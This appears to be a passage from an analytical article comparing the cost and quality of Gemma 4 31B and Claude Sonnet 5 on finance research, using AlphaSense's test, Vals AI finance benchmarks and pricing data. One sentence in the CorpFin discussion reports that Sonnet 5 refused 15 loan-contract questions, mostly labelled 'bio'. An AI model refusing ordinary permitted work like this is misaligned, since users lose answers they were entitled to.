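Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. When AlphaSense published its test on 5 August, these were introductory prices that Anthropic planned to raise to $3 and $15 on 1 September. Anthropic cancelled the increase on 10 August, and its official price list of 31 August, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), lists the lower prices.

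Gemma's price depends on the host. For immediate answers, the hosting company Doubleword charges $0.12 for input and $0.35 for output. Sonnet 5's input price is 17 times as high and its output price 29 times as high. If both models used the same number of tokens, the cost ratio would fall between those two figures, probably near 17, because the models use far more input tokens than output tokens. In the example above, Sonnet 5 would cost 26 cents and Gemma 1.46 cents, a ratio of 18. Something else must contribute a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4 to reach 40.

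Other hosts charge more. W&B's *Google Gemma 4 31B inference overview* lists $0.30 and $1.25. On 5 December, the median across the hosts that Artificial Analysis tracks was $0.17 and $0.40 with reasoning switched off. Cerebras's documentation gives two pairs of prices, $0.99 and $1.49 in the price box and $2.15 and $2.70 in the text. The lower pair is probably current, since Sim, a software platform that offers the model through Cerebras, lists the same prices.

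| Gemma's host | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Sonnet 5's price as a multiple (input, output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubleword, cheapest tier | $0.06 | $0.18 | 33, 56 |
| Doubleword, immediate answers | $0.12 | $0.35 | 17, 29 |
| Median host, December | $0.17 | $0.40 | 12, 25 |
| W&B | $0.30 | $1.25 | 7, 8 |
| Cerebras, lower price | $0.99 | $1.49 | 2, 7 |
| Cerebras, higher price | $2.15 | $2.70 | 0.9, 4 |

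The Cerebras price is hard to reconcile with AlphaSense's claim. Even at the lower of the two prices, Sonnet 5 would have to use 6 to 20 times as many tokens as Gemma to cost 40 times as much, which seems unlikely. AlphaSense may have negotiated a discount, but it would have to be almost 90% to match Doubleword's input price. Or AlphaSense may have calculated the saving using another host's prices.

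A customer who pays list prices may have to choose between Gemma's low cost and its speed on Cerebras, although Ackerson and Campos present the two as available together.

### Why Sonnet 5 uses more tokens

Models split text into tokens differently, so the same document can become more tokens for one model than for another. Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer, the component that does the splitting. Anthropic says it produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's from the same text, though the figure depends on the content.

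The increase was larger on the credit agreements, where Vals AI recorded about 132,000 tokens per question for Sonnet 5 and 79,000 for Sonnet 4.6, a rise of 66%. The tokenizer is probably the main reason. Claude Opus went from 75,000 tokens in version 4.6 to 131,000 in version 4.7, which also introduced a new tokenizer, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 stayed within 3,000 tokens of the 4.7 figure. Models that reason differently are unlikely to have such similar counts unless most of the tokens come from the input they share.

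Almost all of the additional 53,000 tokens must have been input rather than reasoning, even though Vals AI ran Sonnet 5 at maximum effort. Sonnet 5 took only 19 seconds per question, and Artificial Analysis measured its output speed at about 100 tokens a second, so it can't have written much more than 2,000 tokens per question.

A 30% increase would account for only 24,000 of those. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found a 46% increase when he compared the Opus 4.7 and 4.6 tokenizers on one long English prompt. If Sonnet 5's tokenizer produces the same increase, that would account for 37,000. Contracts may split into even more tokens than ordinary prose, or Vals AI may have given the newer models more text.

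The new tokenizer offset Sonnet 5's lower price per token. At list prices, reading 132,000 tokens with Sonnet 5 costs about 26 cents, compared with about 24 cents for 79,000 tokens with Sonnet 4.6.

Vals AI's table does not include Gemma, but most recent models from other companies used between 80,000 and 87,000 tokens. If Gemma is similar, Sonnet 5 needs at least 1.5 times as many tokens for the same text. That alone would raise the ratio in the example from 18 to 27. One more search would be enough to account for the rest of the forty-fold difference, as the third row below shows.

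| Assumptions about Sonnet 5 | Gemma's host | Sonnet 5, cents per question | Gemma, cents per question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 and $10, same number of tokens as Gemma | Doubleword | 26 | 1.46 | 18 |
| $2 and $10, 1.5 times the tokens | Doubleword | 39 | 1.46 | 27 |
| $2 and $10, 1.5 times the tokens, five searches instead of four | Doubleword | 55 | 1.46 | 38 |
| $3 and $15, 1.5 times the tokens | Doubleword | 59 | 1.46 | 40 |
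| $2 and $10, 1.5 times the tokens | Cerebras, lower price | 39 | 11.5 | 3.4 |

Another possible explanation, shown in the fourth row, is that AlphaSense used the $3 and $15 prices that Anthropic still planned to charge when the article came out. Artificial Analysis used those prices when it reviewed Sonnet 5 in June. If AlphaSense did too, about a third of the published saving does not exist, because the price increase never took effect. The token counts would show which explanation is right.

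There is some evidence that Sonnet 5 uses more tokens than other models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an average cost per task of $1.53 for Sonnet 5 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, both at maximum effort, on its general index of difficult tasks. Every Sonnet 5 token price is 40% of the Opus 4.8 price, so with equal token use Sonnet 5 would have cost $0.72 per task. It must have used about twice as many tokens, weighted by price. The two models seem to share a tokenizer, so the difference comes from how they work through the tasks.

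AlphaSense's test also shows that token use alone can cause large differences in cost. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 have the same token prices, yet Opus 5 cost five times as much per question because of its over-fetching. According to Ackerson and Campos, the same model costs roughly three times as much per question with plain vector search as with AlphaSense Search. The factor of 40 could therefore be larger or smaller with another search system, depending on which model wastes more tokens on poor results.

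No comparable figures exist for Gemma. Vals AI ran it on Google's own service, which charges nothing for it, so Vals AI lists its token costs as zero.

### Effort, caching and batches

The effort setting may affect the ratio more than the tokenizer does. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 took about six times as many turns at maximum effort as at low effort on a test of office work. Each turn can require processing the conversation again, so the cost can rise quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Low)の知能、性能、料金の分析* lists a cost of $0.51 per task at low effort on a later version of the general index, about a third of the $1.53 in July. The two versions contain different tests, so this comparison is rough.

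Reasoning is on by default for Sonnet 5 but off for Gemma on Cerebras. If AlphaSense kept both defaults, part of the cost difference comes from Sonnet 5's reasoning.

Caching narrows the gap because it saves more on Sonnet 5. Per million tokens, Anthropic charges $0.20 for input it has already cached, a tenth of the normal price, and $2.50 to store new input for five minutes. In the example, 68,000 of the 110,000 input tokens are repeated. With caching, Sonnet 5's cost falls from 39 cents to 24, which is 16 times the cost of Gemma at Doubleword instead of 27 times, assuming no caching discount for Gemma.

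Such discounts appear to be small where they exist. For a workload of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output, Artificial Analysis calculates a price of $1.54 per million tokens for Sonnet 5 and $0.17 for Gemma, so Sonnet 5 costs about 9 times as much per token. Ackerson and Campos don't say whether they used caching. If they did, Sonnet 5 must have used several times as many tokens as Gemma to cost 40 times as much.

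Batch processing, which offers lower prices for delayed answers, barely changes the cost ratio if both models use it. Anthropic halves its prices to $1 and $5, and Doubleword's cheapest tier is also about half its price for immediate answers. Comparing Gemma's batch price with Sonnet 5's normal price would give ratios of 33 and 56, enough to produce a factor of 40 if both models used the same number of tokens. But batches suit this work badly, because each search depends on the results of the previous one. Doubleword's sample code allows 24 hours for a batch, so a five-step question could take days.

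### When running Gemma costs more than buying Sonnet 5

A firm that runs Gemma itself pays for hardware by the hour, even when the hardware is idle. *Gemma 4 31B Serves at 23 Tokens/Sec on $2.80/Hr GCP L4s* describes a modest set-up with two Nvidia chips, rented from Google Cloud for $2.80 an hour. The set-up produces 23.4 tokens a second, or about 84,000 an hour, so a million output tokens cost about $33. That is more than three times Sonnet 5's price and 95 times Doubleword's.

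Suppose a small investment firm asks 100 questions a day like the one in the example and leaves the machine on all the time.

| Option | Cost per day | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma on two rented chips, 24 hours | $67.20 | 67 cents |
| Gemma on two rented chips, 10 hours | $28.00 | 28 cents |
| Sonnet 5, 1.5 times the tokens, no caching | $39.00 | 39 cents |
| Gemma from Doubleword | $1.46 | 1.5 cents |

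Writing the answers and search requests would keep the chips busy for less than five hours, and reading the passages would add to that. The firm also pays for the idle hours, so Gemma costs 1.7 times as much as Sonnet 5. The firm would need about 170 questions a day to break even. Switching the machine off outside a 10-hour working day would make Gemma cheaper than Sonnet 5, but by less than a third. Caching would bring Sonnet 5 down to 24 cents, below Gemma again. These figures exclude the wages of whoever maintains the machine.

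The speed in this case understates what a server can do with many users at once. Hosts can charge so little per token because they process many customers' requests together. They also spread the cost of idle time over all their customers. Cerebras, for example, states in its AWS listing that customers pay nothing for idle periods. A large bank with steady demand could pay much less per token than the small firm, but a firm with occasional questions is better off buying Gemma by the token unless it has to keep its data in-house. The rented set-up also uses a compressed version of the model, whose answers may be slightly worse than those AlphaSense graded.

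### Prices in December 2026

Sonnet 5 still costs $2 and $10. If AlphaSense paid roughly Doubleword's price for Gemma, using December's median host price instead would lower the factor of 40 to about 29. Replacing Sonnet 5 with its successor, Sonnet 5.5, would lower it further, to about 20, if the full 30% saving per task that Anthropic reports applied to finance questions.

Some proprietary models now cost almost as little as Gemma. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model at the time, by about 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) links the cuts partly to competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Luna's input price is only slightly above the median for Gemma, and its output price is three times the median. A firm that wants a cheaper model than Sonnet 5 no longer has to choose an open-weight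 one, though AlphaSense did not include Luna in its table, so Luna's quality on these questions is unknown.

The ratio between a firm's total bills would be smaller than any of these ratios, because they cover only the cost of tokens. If the search system cost 10 cents per question, for instance, the total in the example would be 49 cents with Sonnet 5 and 11.5 cents with Gemma from Doubleword, a ratio of about 4 instead of 27.

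## What other finance tests show

The outside test most like AlphaSense's is Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, in which models research questions about companies' public filings. Gemma 4 31B and Sonnet 5 were scored on different versions of it, so the scores don't establish which model is better, but they suggest that Gemma is well behind when a model has to do its own searching. The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that a cheap open-weight model can match a Claude Sonnet model on finance research. In November 2026, another open-weight model tied with Sonnet 5's successor at about one-fortieth of the cost.

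### How Finance Agent works

Version 2 of the test has 927 questions, written at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Each has a single correct answer. Vals AI keeps 450 of the questions secret and calculates the published scores from those alone, so that developers can't tune their models to the scored questions.

One example question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers rebates in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer. American insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. The model has to find the annual reports and divide medical costs by premiums, which gives 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025. Centene as a whole was above the minimum in both years and closer to it in 2020. A model that divided by premium and service revenue combined would get 83.1% for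 2020 and wrongly report that Centene had fallen short.

The model has six tools, which search the US regulator's database of filings, search the web, download a page, look up passages in downloaded pages, do calculations and fetch share prices. It has up to two hours per question and must choose which filings to read and when to stop reading.

Each question has a list of weighted checks, as in AlphaSense's rubrics, but some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or figures that a usable answer must contain. An answer that misses any dealbreaker gets zero. Three model judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade every answer. Each model takes the test three times, and the published score is the average.

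### Gemma and Sonnet on different versions

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v1.1 | 50.79% | 63.33% | No result found |
| Finance Agent v2 | No result | 51.03% | 53.91% |
| CorpFin | 59.67% (one part only) | 65.31% | 66.98% |

The best direct comparison is between Gemma and Sonnet 5's predecessor on Vals AI's older test, *Finance Agent v1.1*. It has 337 secret questions, many of them easier than those in version 2. One sample question asks how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The model only has to add up three monthly figures from each of two annual reports and compare the totals. Version 1.1 also has no calculator, share-price tool or dealbreakers. A single OpenAI model grades each answer three times.

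Gemma scored 12.5 points lower than Sonnet 4.6. With 337 questions, the margin of error on that gap is about ±7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 by about 3 points on version 2, so Gemma would probably trail Sonnet 5 by at least as much as it trailed Sonnet 4.6.

Three models have scores on both versions, which allows a rough estimate of Gemma's score on version 2. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 64.4% to 51.5%, Sonnet 4.6 from 63.3% to 51.0%, and DeepSeek V4 from 60.4% to 44.1%. If Gemma also lost 12 to 16 points, it would score 34% to 38%, or 15 to 19 points less than Sonnet 5. However, all three models started above 60%, and a weaker model might lose more or less.

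Gemma was also slow, averaging about 89 minutes per question in Vals AI's version 1.1 results on Google's own service. At that speed, some of its answers on version 2 would probably miss the two-hour limit and score zero. A faster host such as Cerebras should remove that problem, so the slowness is due more to the service than to the model.

The gap was smaller on CorpFin, a test on long credit agreements in which the models don't have to search. Vals AI gives each model one of three amounts of text: only the pages it needs, about 80 pages that include the answer, or as much of the contract as fits in its context window. Gemma's 59.67% is for the 80-page variant, while Sonnet 5's 66.98% comes from the main leaderboard, so the difference of about 7 points is only a rough guide. Sonnet 5 might have scored slightly higher if it had not refused 15 of the 858 questions when Vals AI first tested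 it in June. Most of the refusals were labeled "bio", although the questions were about loans.

### Eight models on both tests

Eight of the nine models in AlphaSense's table also took version 2 of Finance Agent. Gemma is the exception.

| Model | AlphaSense score | Finance Agent v2 | Cost per question, v2 | Tokens per question, v2 | CorpFin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.73 | 53.8% | $1.25 | 730,000 | 64.4% |
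| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.60 | 53.9% | $4.22 | 727,000 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46 | 58.6% | $5.12 | 1,260,000 | 73.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.44 | 53.1% | $1.91 | 1,060,000 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.34 | 53.9% | $0.75 | 388,000 | 67.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.31 | 49.7% | $0.71 | 631,000 | 66.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 31.0% | $0.60 | 716,000 | 60.6% |
| Inkling | 1.29 | 46.6% | $1.00 | 2,020,000 | 68.6% |

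AlphaSense's ranking broadly agrees with Finance Agent's. The two tests have eight models in common and put 22 of the 28 pairs in the same order. GLM-5.2, Haiku 4.5 and Inkling take the last three places in both. Three of the six pairs ordered differently are less than a point apart on Finance Agent, which is too close to rank them. Of the other three pairs, two include Opus 5 and one is Haiku 4.5 and Inkling.

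Opus 5 did best of the eight models on Finance Agent. It scored nearly 5 points higher than Opus 4.8 there, while using 73% more tokens and costing 21% more. In AlphaSense's test, it cost five times as much as Opus 4.8 and scored lower. Its extra reading seems to have helped on Finance Agent, so the over-fetching that Ackerson and Campos describe may come partly from how Opus 5 works with their harness.

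Sonnet 5 also looks much better on Finance Agent, where it scored the same as Opus 4.8 for less than a fifth of the cost, even though Vals AI ran it at maximum effort. Only GLM-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 cost less on this test, although Ackerson and Campos call Sonnet 5 expensive compared with the alternatives. Sonnet 5 cost so little because it used the fewest tokens of the eight models. That makes it less likely that heavy token use explains much of AlphaSense's forty-fold cost difference, though Sonnet 5 may have searched more in AlphaSense's harness.

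Gemma's cost advantage over Sonnet 5 would probably be much smaller on this test. To be 40 times cheaper, Gemma would have to answer a question for less than 2 cents. At Doubleword's price of $0.12 per million input tokens, that buys about 156,000 tokens, fewer than any model on the leaderboard with a published count has used. A more typical 700,000 tokens would cost about 8 cents, which would make Sonnet 5 about 9 times as expensive as Gemma.

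Finance Agent's results support AlphaSense's cost findings. In both tests, Kimi K3 cost more per question than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its tokens are cheaper.

### Why Haiku 4.5 falls so far behind

The results differ most on the gap between Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 scores 0.04 higher (about 3%) on AlphaSense's scale and 23 points higher (74%) on Finance Agent.

AlphaSense's ready-made search system could produce this difference by doing the searching, which Haiku does badly. On Finance Agent, Haiku has to find the right filing and page itself. Vals AI reports that weaker models spend more of their tool calls on exploratory searches that don't lead to correct answers, while stronger ones find the source and move on to calculations. Haiku used nearly twice as many tokens as Sonnet 5, and the difference in the amount of text was probably larger, because Sonnet 5's tokenizer splits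 the same text into more tokens.

The CorpFin scores fit this explanation. Sonnet 5's lead over Haiku shrank from 23 points on Finance Agent to 6 on CorpFin, where the models got the text without having to search for it. Inkling, 7 points behind Sonnet 5 on Finance Agent, scored slightly higher than it on CorpFin. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models fell from 28 points to 13. Vals AI also notes that smaller models trail larger ones by less on CorpFin than on other tests.

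But CorpFin also requires less calculation, which could account for some of the smaller gap. Most leading models use the calculator more than any other tool on Finance Agent, whereas few of AlphaSense's questions mainly test calculation. One of the harder Finance Agent questions requires a discounted cash flow valuation. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 12 steps, running many calculations at once, and passed most of the checks. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano needed 34 steps, most of them single calculations. It got zero on most checks because its figures were slightly off, which a better search system would not have fixed.

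The dealbreakers can also turn a modest difference in accuracy into a large difference in scores. Suppose every question had five dealbreakers and nothing else counted. A model that got each fact right with probability *p*, independently of the others, would have an expected score of

$$S = p^5$$

A model with 88.4% accuracy on single facts would then score 54%, about the same as Sonnet 5, and one with 79.1% accuracy would score 31%, the same as Haiku. A 9-point gap per fact becomes a 23-point gap per question. AlphaSense gives credit for each requirement separately, so the gap in its scores would be closer to 9 points.

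If good search closes the gap between Haiku and Sonnet 5, Haiku really is nearly as useful to AlphaSense's customers, and Gemma may be as well. If the gap closes because of the grading, the cheaper models still make more of the errors that ruin an answer, and AlphaSense's scale gives those errors too little weight. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. CorpFin suggests that search matters a good deal, but Haiku was still 6 points behind there when it was given the text.

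The Web Search Index, part of Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, compares search tools while keeping the model and harness the same. All the entries so far use GPT-5.6 Sol. Running Gemma, Haiku and Sonnet 5 with several search tools in the same setup would show whether the gaps between them shrink as the search improves.

### General tests of Gemma and Sonnet 5

Artificial Analysis combines ten tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 15 on the index with reasoning switched on. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Gemma 4 12B* lists a score of 38 for Sonnet 5 at maximum effort in the same month. Two of the tests changed slightly between the two scores, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Even at low effort, Sonnet 5 scored 24.

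The gap was also large around the time of AlphaSense's test, when the index had an easier mix of tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Gemma 4 31B* lists scores of 30 for Gemma and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sonnet 5 scored 53 when Artificial Analysis reviewed it at the end of June. Gemma and Sonnet 5 can't be compared on the current version of the index, introduced in the autumn, because Artificial Analysis lists a score of 4 for Gemma but none for Sonnet 5.

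These results support AlphaSense on cost more than on quality. Gemma without reasoning cost about 4 cents per task on the summer version of the index, and Sonnet 5 at maximum effort cost $1.53 in July, about 38 times as much. A forty-fold difference is therefore plausible when Sonnet 5 runs at full effort on long tasks, but Gemma scored only 22 without reasoning.

Most of the index has little to do with AlphaSense's questions, and Gemma's scores vary widely across it. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemma scored 69.7% on questions about long documents, the part most like reading passages from a search system, but only 4.9% on operating simulated business software and 1.4% on research-level physics. A model with these scores could do well when AlphaSense Search supplies the evidence and still fail at most of the other work that Sonnet 5 can do.

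One of Gemma's weaknesses does matter for finance research, because it tends to guess when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and measures whether a model admits ignorance. The hallucination rate is

$$H = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A low rate means that a model usually declines to answer, or answers only in part, when it can't answer correctly. Gemma answers 19.9% of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 85.5% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 20 right and 68 wrong, and leave 12 unanswered or partly answered. On an earlier version of the test, where a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported −45 for Gemma and −10 for GPT-5.

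Gemma's poor memory for facts shouldn't matter much with AlphaSense Search, which supplies them. The guessing could matter whenever the search finds nothing, such as when a private company has not disclosed its revenue or a restaurant chain has not yet reported its quarter. An analyst would want the model to leave that line blank. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how often Gemma invents a figure when it has documents to read, and no comparable result for Sonnet 5 is available here. The guessing is therefore a risk to check, and the test doesn't prove that the two models differ.

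Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is more favorable to Gemma. It has 59 tasks about failures in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. In each task, the model searches a folder of logs, alerts and other records with typed commands, then names the causes of the failure. It scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it named that are correct.

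| Model | Score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | Not given | $5.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | 58 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30% | 83 | $2.23 |

Gemma beat Google's Gemini model by 7 points at one-sixteenth of the cost. With only 59 tasks, the lead could be luck, but Gemma at least kept up. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated for too long tended to blame side effects as well as the real cause. Gemma evidently can work through dozens of steps and stop at a sensible point, at least when all the evidence is in one folder. Working from one folder is closer to AlphaSense's set-up than searching the open web is, although these tasks have nothing to do with finance.

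### A similar tie in November

Version 2.1 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* provides the best independent evidence that cheap models can match expensive ones on finance research. These are some of its results as of 19 November 2026.

| Model | Score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3.5 minutes |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 5 minutes |
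| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.28% | $6.95 | 34 minutes |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 64.26% | $0.18 | 11 minutes |
| Muse Ember | 63.83% | $0.06 | 1.5 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 38 minutes |

Inkling 2 Small comes from the American company Thinking Machines, whose original Inkling was last in AlphaSense's table. According to Vals AI, it is the best open-weight model on this version of the test. It scored within 0.3 points of Sonnet 5.5, which cost 39 times as much.

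The ratio is close to AlphaSense's 40 by coincidence, but the two have similar causes. Sonnet 5.5's list prices are 7 times Inkling 2 Small's for input and 10 times for output, and Sonnet 5.5 used 3.5 times as many tokens. Together, these differences give a cost ratio between 23 and 35. Discounts for cached input probably account for most of the rest, since Inkling 2 Small's 860,000 tokens cost 18 cents but would have cost at least 26 cents at full price.

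This tie is more persuasive than AlphaSense's because the models did their own searching, the judges had correct answers to check against, and the firm that ran the test doesn't sell a search system that the result would promote. Readers can also see how many tokens each model used. Still, the two models could easily score a few points apart on a different set of 450 questions.

Changes to the test can have larger effects. For version 2.1, Vals AI brought in new judges and revised the questions and rubrics. Sonnet 5.5 rose from 58.1% to 67.3%, while Meta's Muse Spark Open slipped from 61.3% to 60.7%, so Sonnet 5.5 went from 3 points behind to nearly 7 points ahead. On the old version, Inkling 2 Small might not have tied with Sonnet 5.5. But several models that cost less than 20 cents per question are within 4 points of Sonnet 5.5, so the broader pattern doesn't depend on that one tie.

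The tie also doesn't extend to other kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, Vals AI lists 53% for Sonnet 5.5 and 13% for Inkling 2 Small.

None of this is evidence that Gemma matches Sonnet 5, because Inkling 2 Small is a newer model from a different developer. Models closer to Gemma's size have done worse. Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters and came out in November, scored 56.5% on version 2.1, 11 points below Sonnet 5.5. On version 2, the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B scored 48.6%, 5 points below Sonnet 5. It cost as much as Sonnet 5, 75 cents per question, because it used more than two and a half times as many tokens.

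## When the cheaper model can replace the dearer one

A firm that wants to move its finance research from Sonnet 5 to Gemma needs four things to be true:

1. Gemma's answers are as good as Sonnet 5's on the questions the firm asks.
2. The switch saves enough money to be worth the trouble.
3. Gemma's errors cost the firm no more than Sonnet 5's.
4. The firm loses nothing else that it values.

AlphaSense's test provides evidence for the first two, but very little for the others.

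### Good enough, at enough volume

Gemma 4 31B may match Claude Sonnet 5 only when it uses AlphaSense Search, since it seems to do much worse when it has to find its own documents. In its June launch post, even Cerebras (2026), which makes money by running Gemma, rated the model's general ability about level with that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weaker than Sonnet 5. Cerebras recommended Gemma to customers who wanted an alternative to Haiku.

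A finance firm can decide how good an answer has to be and then take the cheapest model that meets that standard, even if Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 5 aren't equal in general. LiveKit, which provides software for voice agents, chose Gemma 4 31B in a similar way, by looking for the fastest model that could pass its tests of realistic conversations. AlphaSense's customers already have the search system used in its test, but other firms would have to run their own test.

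That test could easily cost more than the models. If Sonnet 5 costs $0.40 per question and Gemma costs $0.01, running both on 300 old questions costs $123. If an analyst who costs $100 an hour takes ten minutes to grade each of the 600 answers, the grading costs $10,000. Switching to Gemma would save 39 cents per question, so the firm would need about 26,000 questions to recover the cost of the test. That would take 260 working days at 100 questions a day, but only about five at 5,000 a day.

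The number of questions therefore matters more than the cost ratio. If Gemma were 10 times cheaper instead of 40, the saving per question would fall from 39 cents to 36. A firm with 100 questions a day would save about $10,000 a year either way, which is small next to an analyst's salary. The saving matters more to larger users. In a Capgemini survey covered in EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026), 59% of respondents said AI spending was well above expectations or budget.

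AlphaSense is also trying to cut the cost of answering questions without changing models. Many questions need the same groundwork, such as a map of a company's suppliers or a list of the main arguments about its shares. Ackerson and Campos describe software that prepares this material in advance, so the model only has to research what is new. If it works, switching to a cheaper model will save less money.

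### What an undetected error costs

Gemma's habit of guessing when it doesn't know something is a risk here, because a wrong figure can cost far more than the question did. If an undetected error costs *L*, switching pays only if the extra error rate is below

$$\Delta e = \frac{c_{\text{dear}} - c_{\text{cheap}}}{L} = \frac{0.40 - 0.01}{100} = 0.0039$$

With errors at $100 each, Gemma can make at most 0.39 more errors per 100 questions than Sonnet 5 before the firm loses money.

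| Cost of an undetected error | Extra errors per 100 questions at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|
| $1 | 39 |
| $10 | 3.9 |
| $100 | 0.39 |
| $1,000 | 0.039 |

At the $100 break-even rate, Gemma would make about one extra error across AlphaSense's 245 questions, which would not show up in a median. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower, a firm would have to check about 770 questions and find none on which Gemma made a serious error that Sonnet 5 avoided.

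In the podcast interview that 赵 reported, Ackerson cited error rates of 5–9% that a leading AI lab had published for work with market data, and called them unacceptable to any serious investor. If Sonnet 5 made errors at those rates and each error cost $100, the saving from using Gemma would disappear if it made just 4–8% more errors than Sonnet.

Analysts check the figures that matter, so most errors may never reach a decision. Errors they catch only take time to find and fix, but that time is expensive. At $100 an hour, the 39 cents saved per answer pays for 14 seconds of an analyst's time, so the saving disappears if Gemma's answers take 14 seconds longer to check on average.

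Ackerson agreed in the interview that the harm an error does also depends on how the firm uses the answer. Gemma is well suited to a daily news summary, where a mistake might waste a dollar's worth of someone's time. It is a poor choice for producing a debt figure that goes straight into a takeover bid. Ackerson said AlphaSense employs financial analysts to spot-check its automated grading. Those analysts could count the serious errors in Gemma's and Sonnet 5's answers, which would help a buyer more than another comparison of medians.

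### What open weights add and what they cost

A firm that switches to Gemma 4 31B gets more control over the model but loses Sonnet 5's larger context window. It also loses Sonnet 5's greater ability at other kinds of work, unless it keeps using Sonnet 5 for that work.

A firm can run Gemma on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send confidential deal documents to an outside supplier. It can also keep the same version indefinitely, whereas Anthropic guarantees access to Sonnet 5 only until 30 June 2027. This matters to a firm that has spent $10,000 testing a model and doesn't want to test a replacement when the supplier withdraws it.

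Open weights also allow fine-tuning, which means further training a model on examples of a particular job. The hedge fund Bridgewater fine-tuned a model to pick out documents that matter to an investment decision. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that this model, trained on experts' judgements, did better than frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They worked with Thinking Machines, which sells the fine-tuning service they used. Their result suggests that a firm with good examples of its own may be able to improve on Gemma as Google released it.

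Ackerson and Campos stress speed above the other benefits. Cerebras cites an Artificial Analysis measurement of 1,851 output tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, 35 times the speed of a typical GPU service. Sonnet 5 generates about 100 tokens a second, so it would need 40 seconds to produce 4,000 tokens of search queries and answer text, while Gemma on Cerebras would need about two. Running the searches takes the same time with either model. Cerebras's version has a smaller context window, which Sim lists as 131k tokens, half of Gemma's usual size.

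Any hardware company can offer an open-weight model, so customers can switch when a faster service appears. By October, the chip company Groq was running Gemma 4 31B at up to 3,431 tokens a second, according to Hart (2026) in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*. Proprietary models can also run on fast chips, but only if their makers arrange it. OpenAI has done so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which produces up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras's hardware. Only selected customers could use that service when Er (2026) announced it in August in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*.

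A firm that runs Gemma itself has to keep the servers running, install security updates, control access and deal with faults, all of which Anthropic does for Sonnet 5's customers. It also pays for hardware that may stand idle, which can make Gemma more expensive than Sonnet 5 for a small user. Idle hardware is common in larger firms too. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, 81% of those running AI in production said their graphics chips were idle at least half the time.

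In the same survey, 27% of responding firms also could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Such a firm would struggle to respond if someone found a security flaw in one of those models.

Renting Gemma by the token avoids most of this work, but hosts run different versions of the model. *Gemma 4 31B API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, lists 18 hosts, and three of the cheapest run the model in a 4-bit format. This format uses about a quarter of the memory of the original 16-bit version and may make the answers slightly worse, so the firm should test the version it intends to rent.

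### Gemma as a helper

Ackerson and Campos suggest having a frontier model delegate parts of the work to Gemma, rather than replacing Sonnet 5 throughout. For the question about seven restaurant companies, the frontier model could give each company to a separate copy of Gemma. Each copy would search for the sales figures, read the passages and return the relevant lines with their sources. The frontier model would then check them, have Gemma search again for anything missing, and write the 14 lines.

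This can save a lot of money because gathering the material is the most expensive part of the job. In 赵's article, research makes up about 80% of the total cost of financial research, though that figure may include people's time as well as tokens. If gathering makes up a share *g* of the cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, the whole job becomes cheaper by a factor of

$$F = \frac{1}{(1 - g) + g/k}$$

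With *g* = 0.8 and *k* = 40, the factor is 1/0.22, or about 4.5. Even if the gathering were free, it would be only 5, because the remaining 20% would still cost the same.

| Who does the work | Gathering, cents | Everything else, cents | Total, cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Gemma gathers, Sonnet 5 does the rest | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

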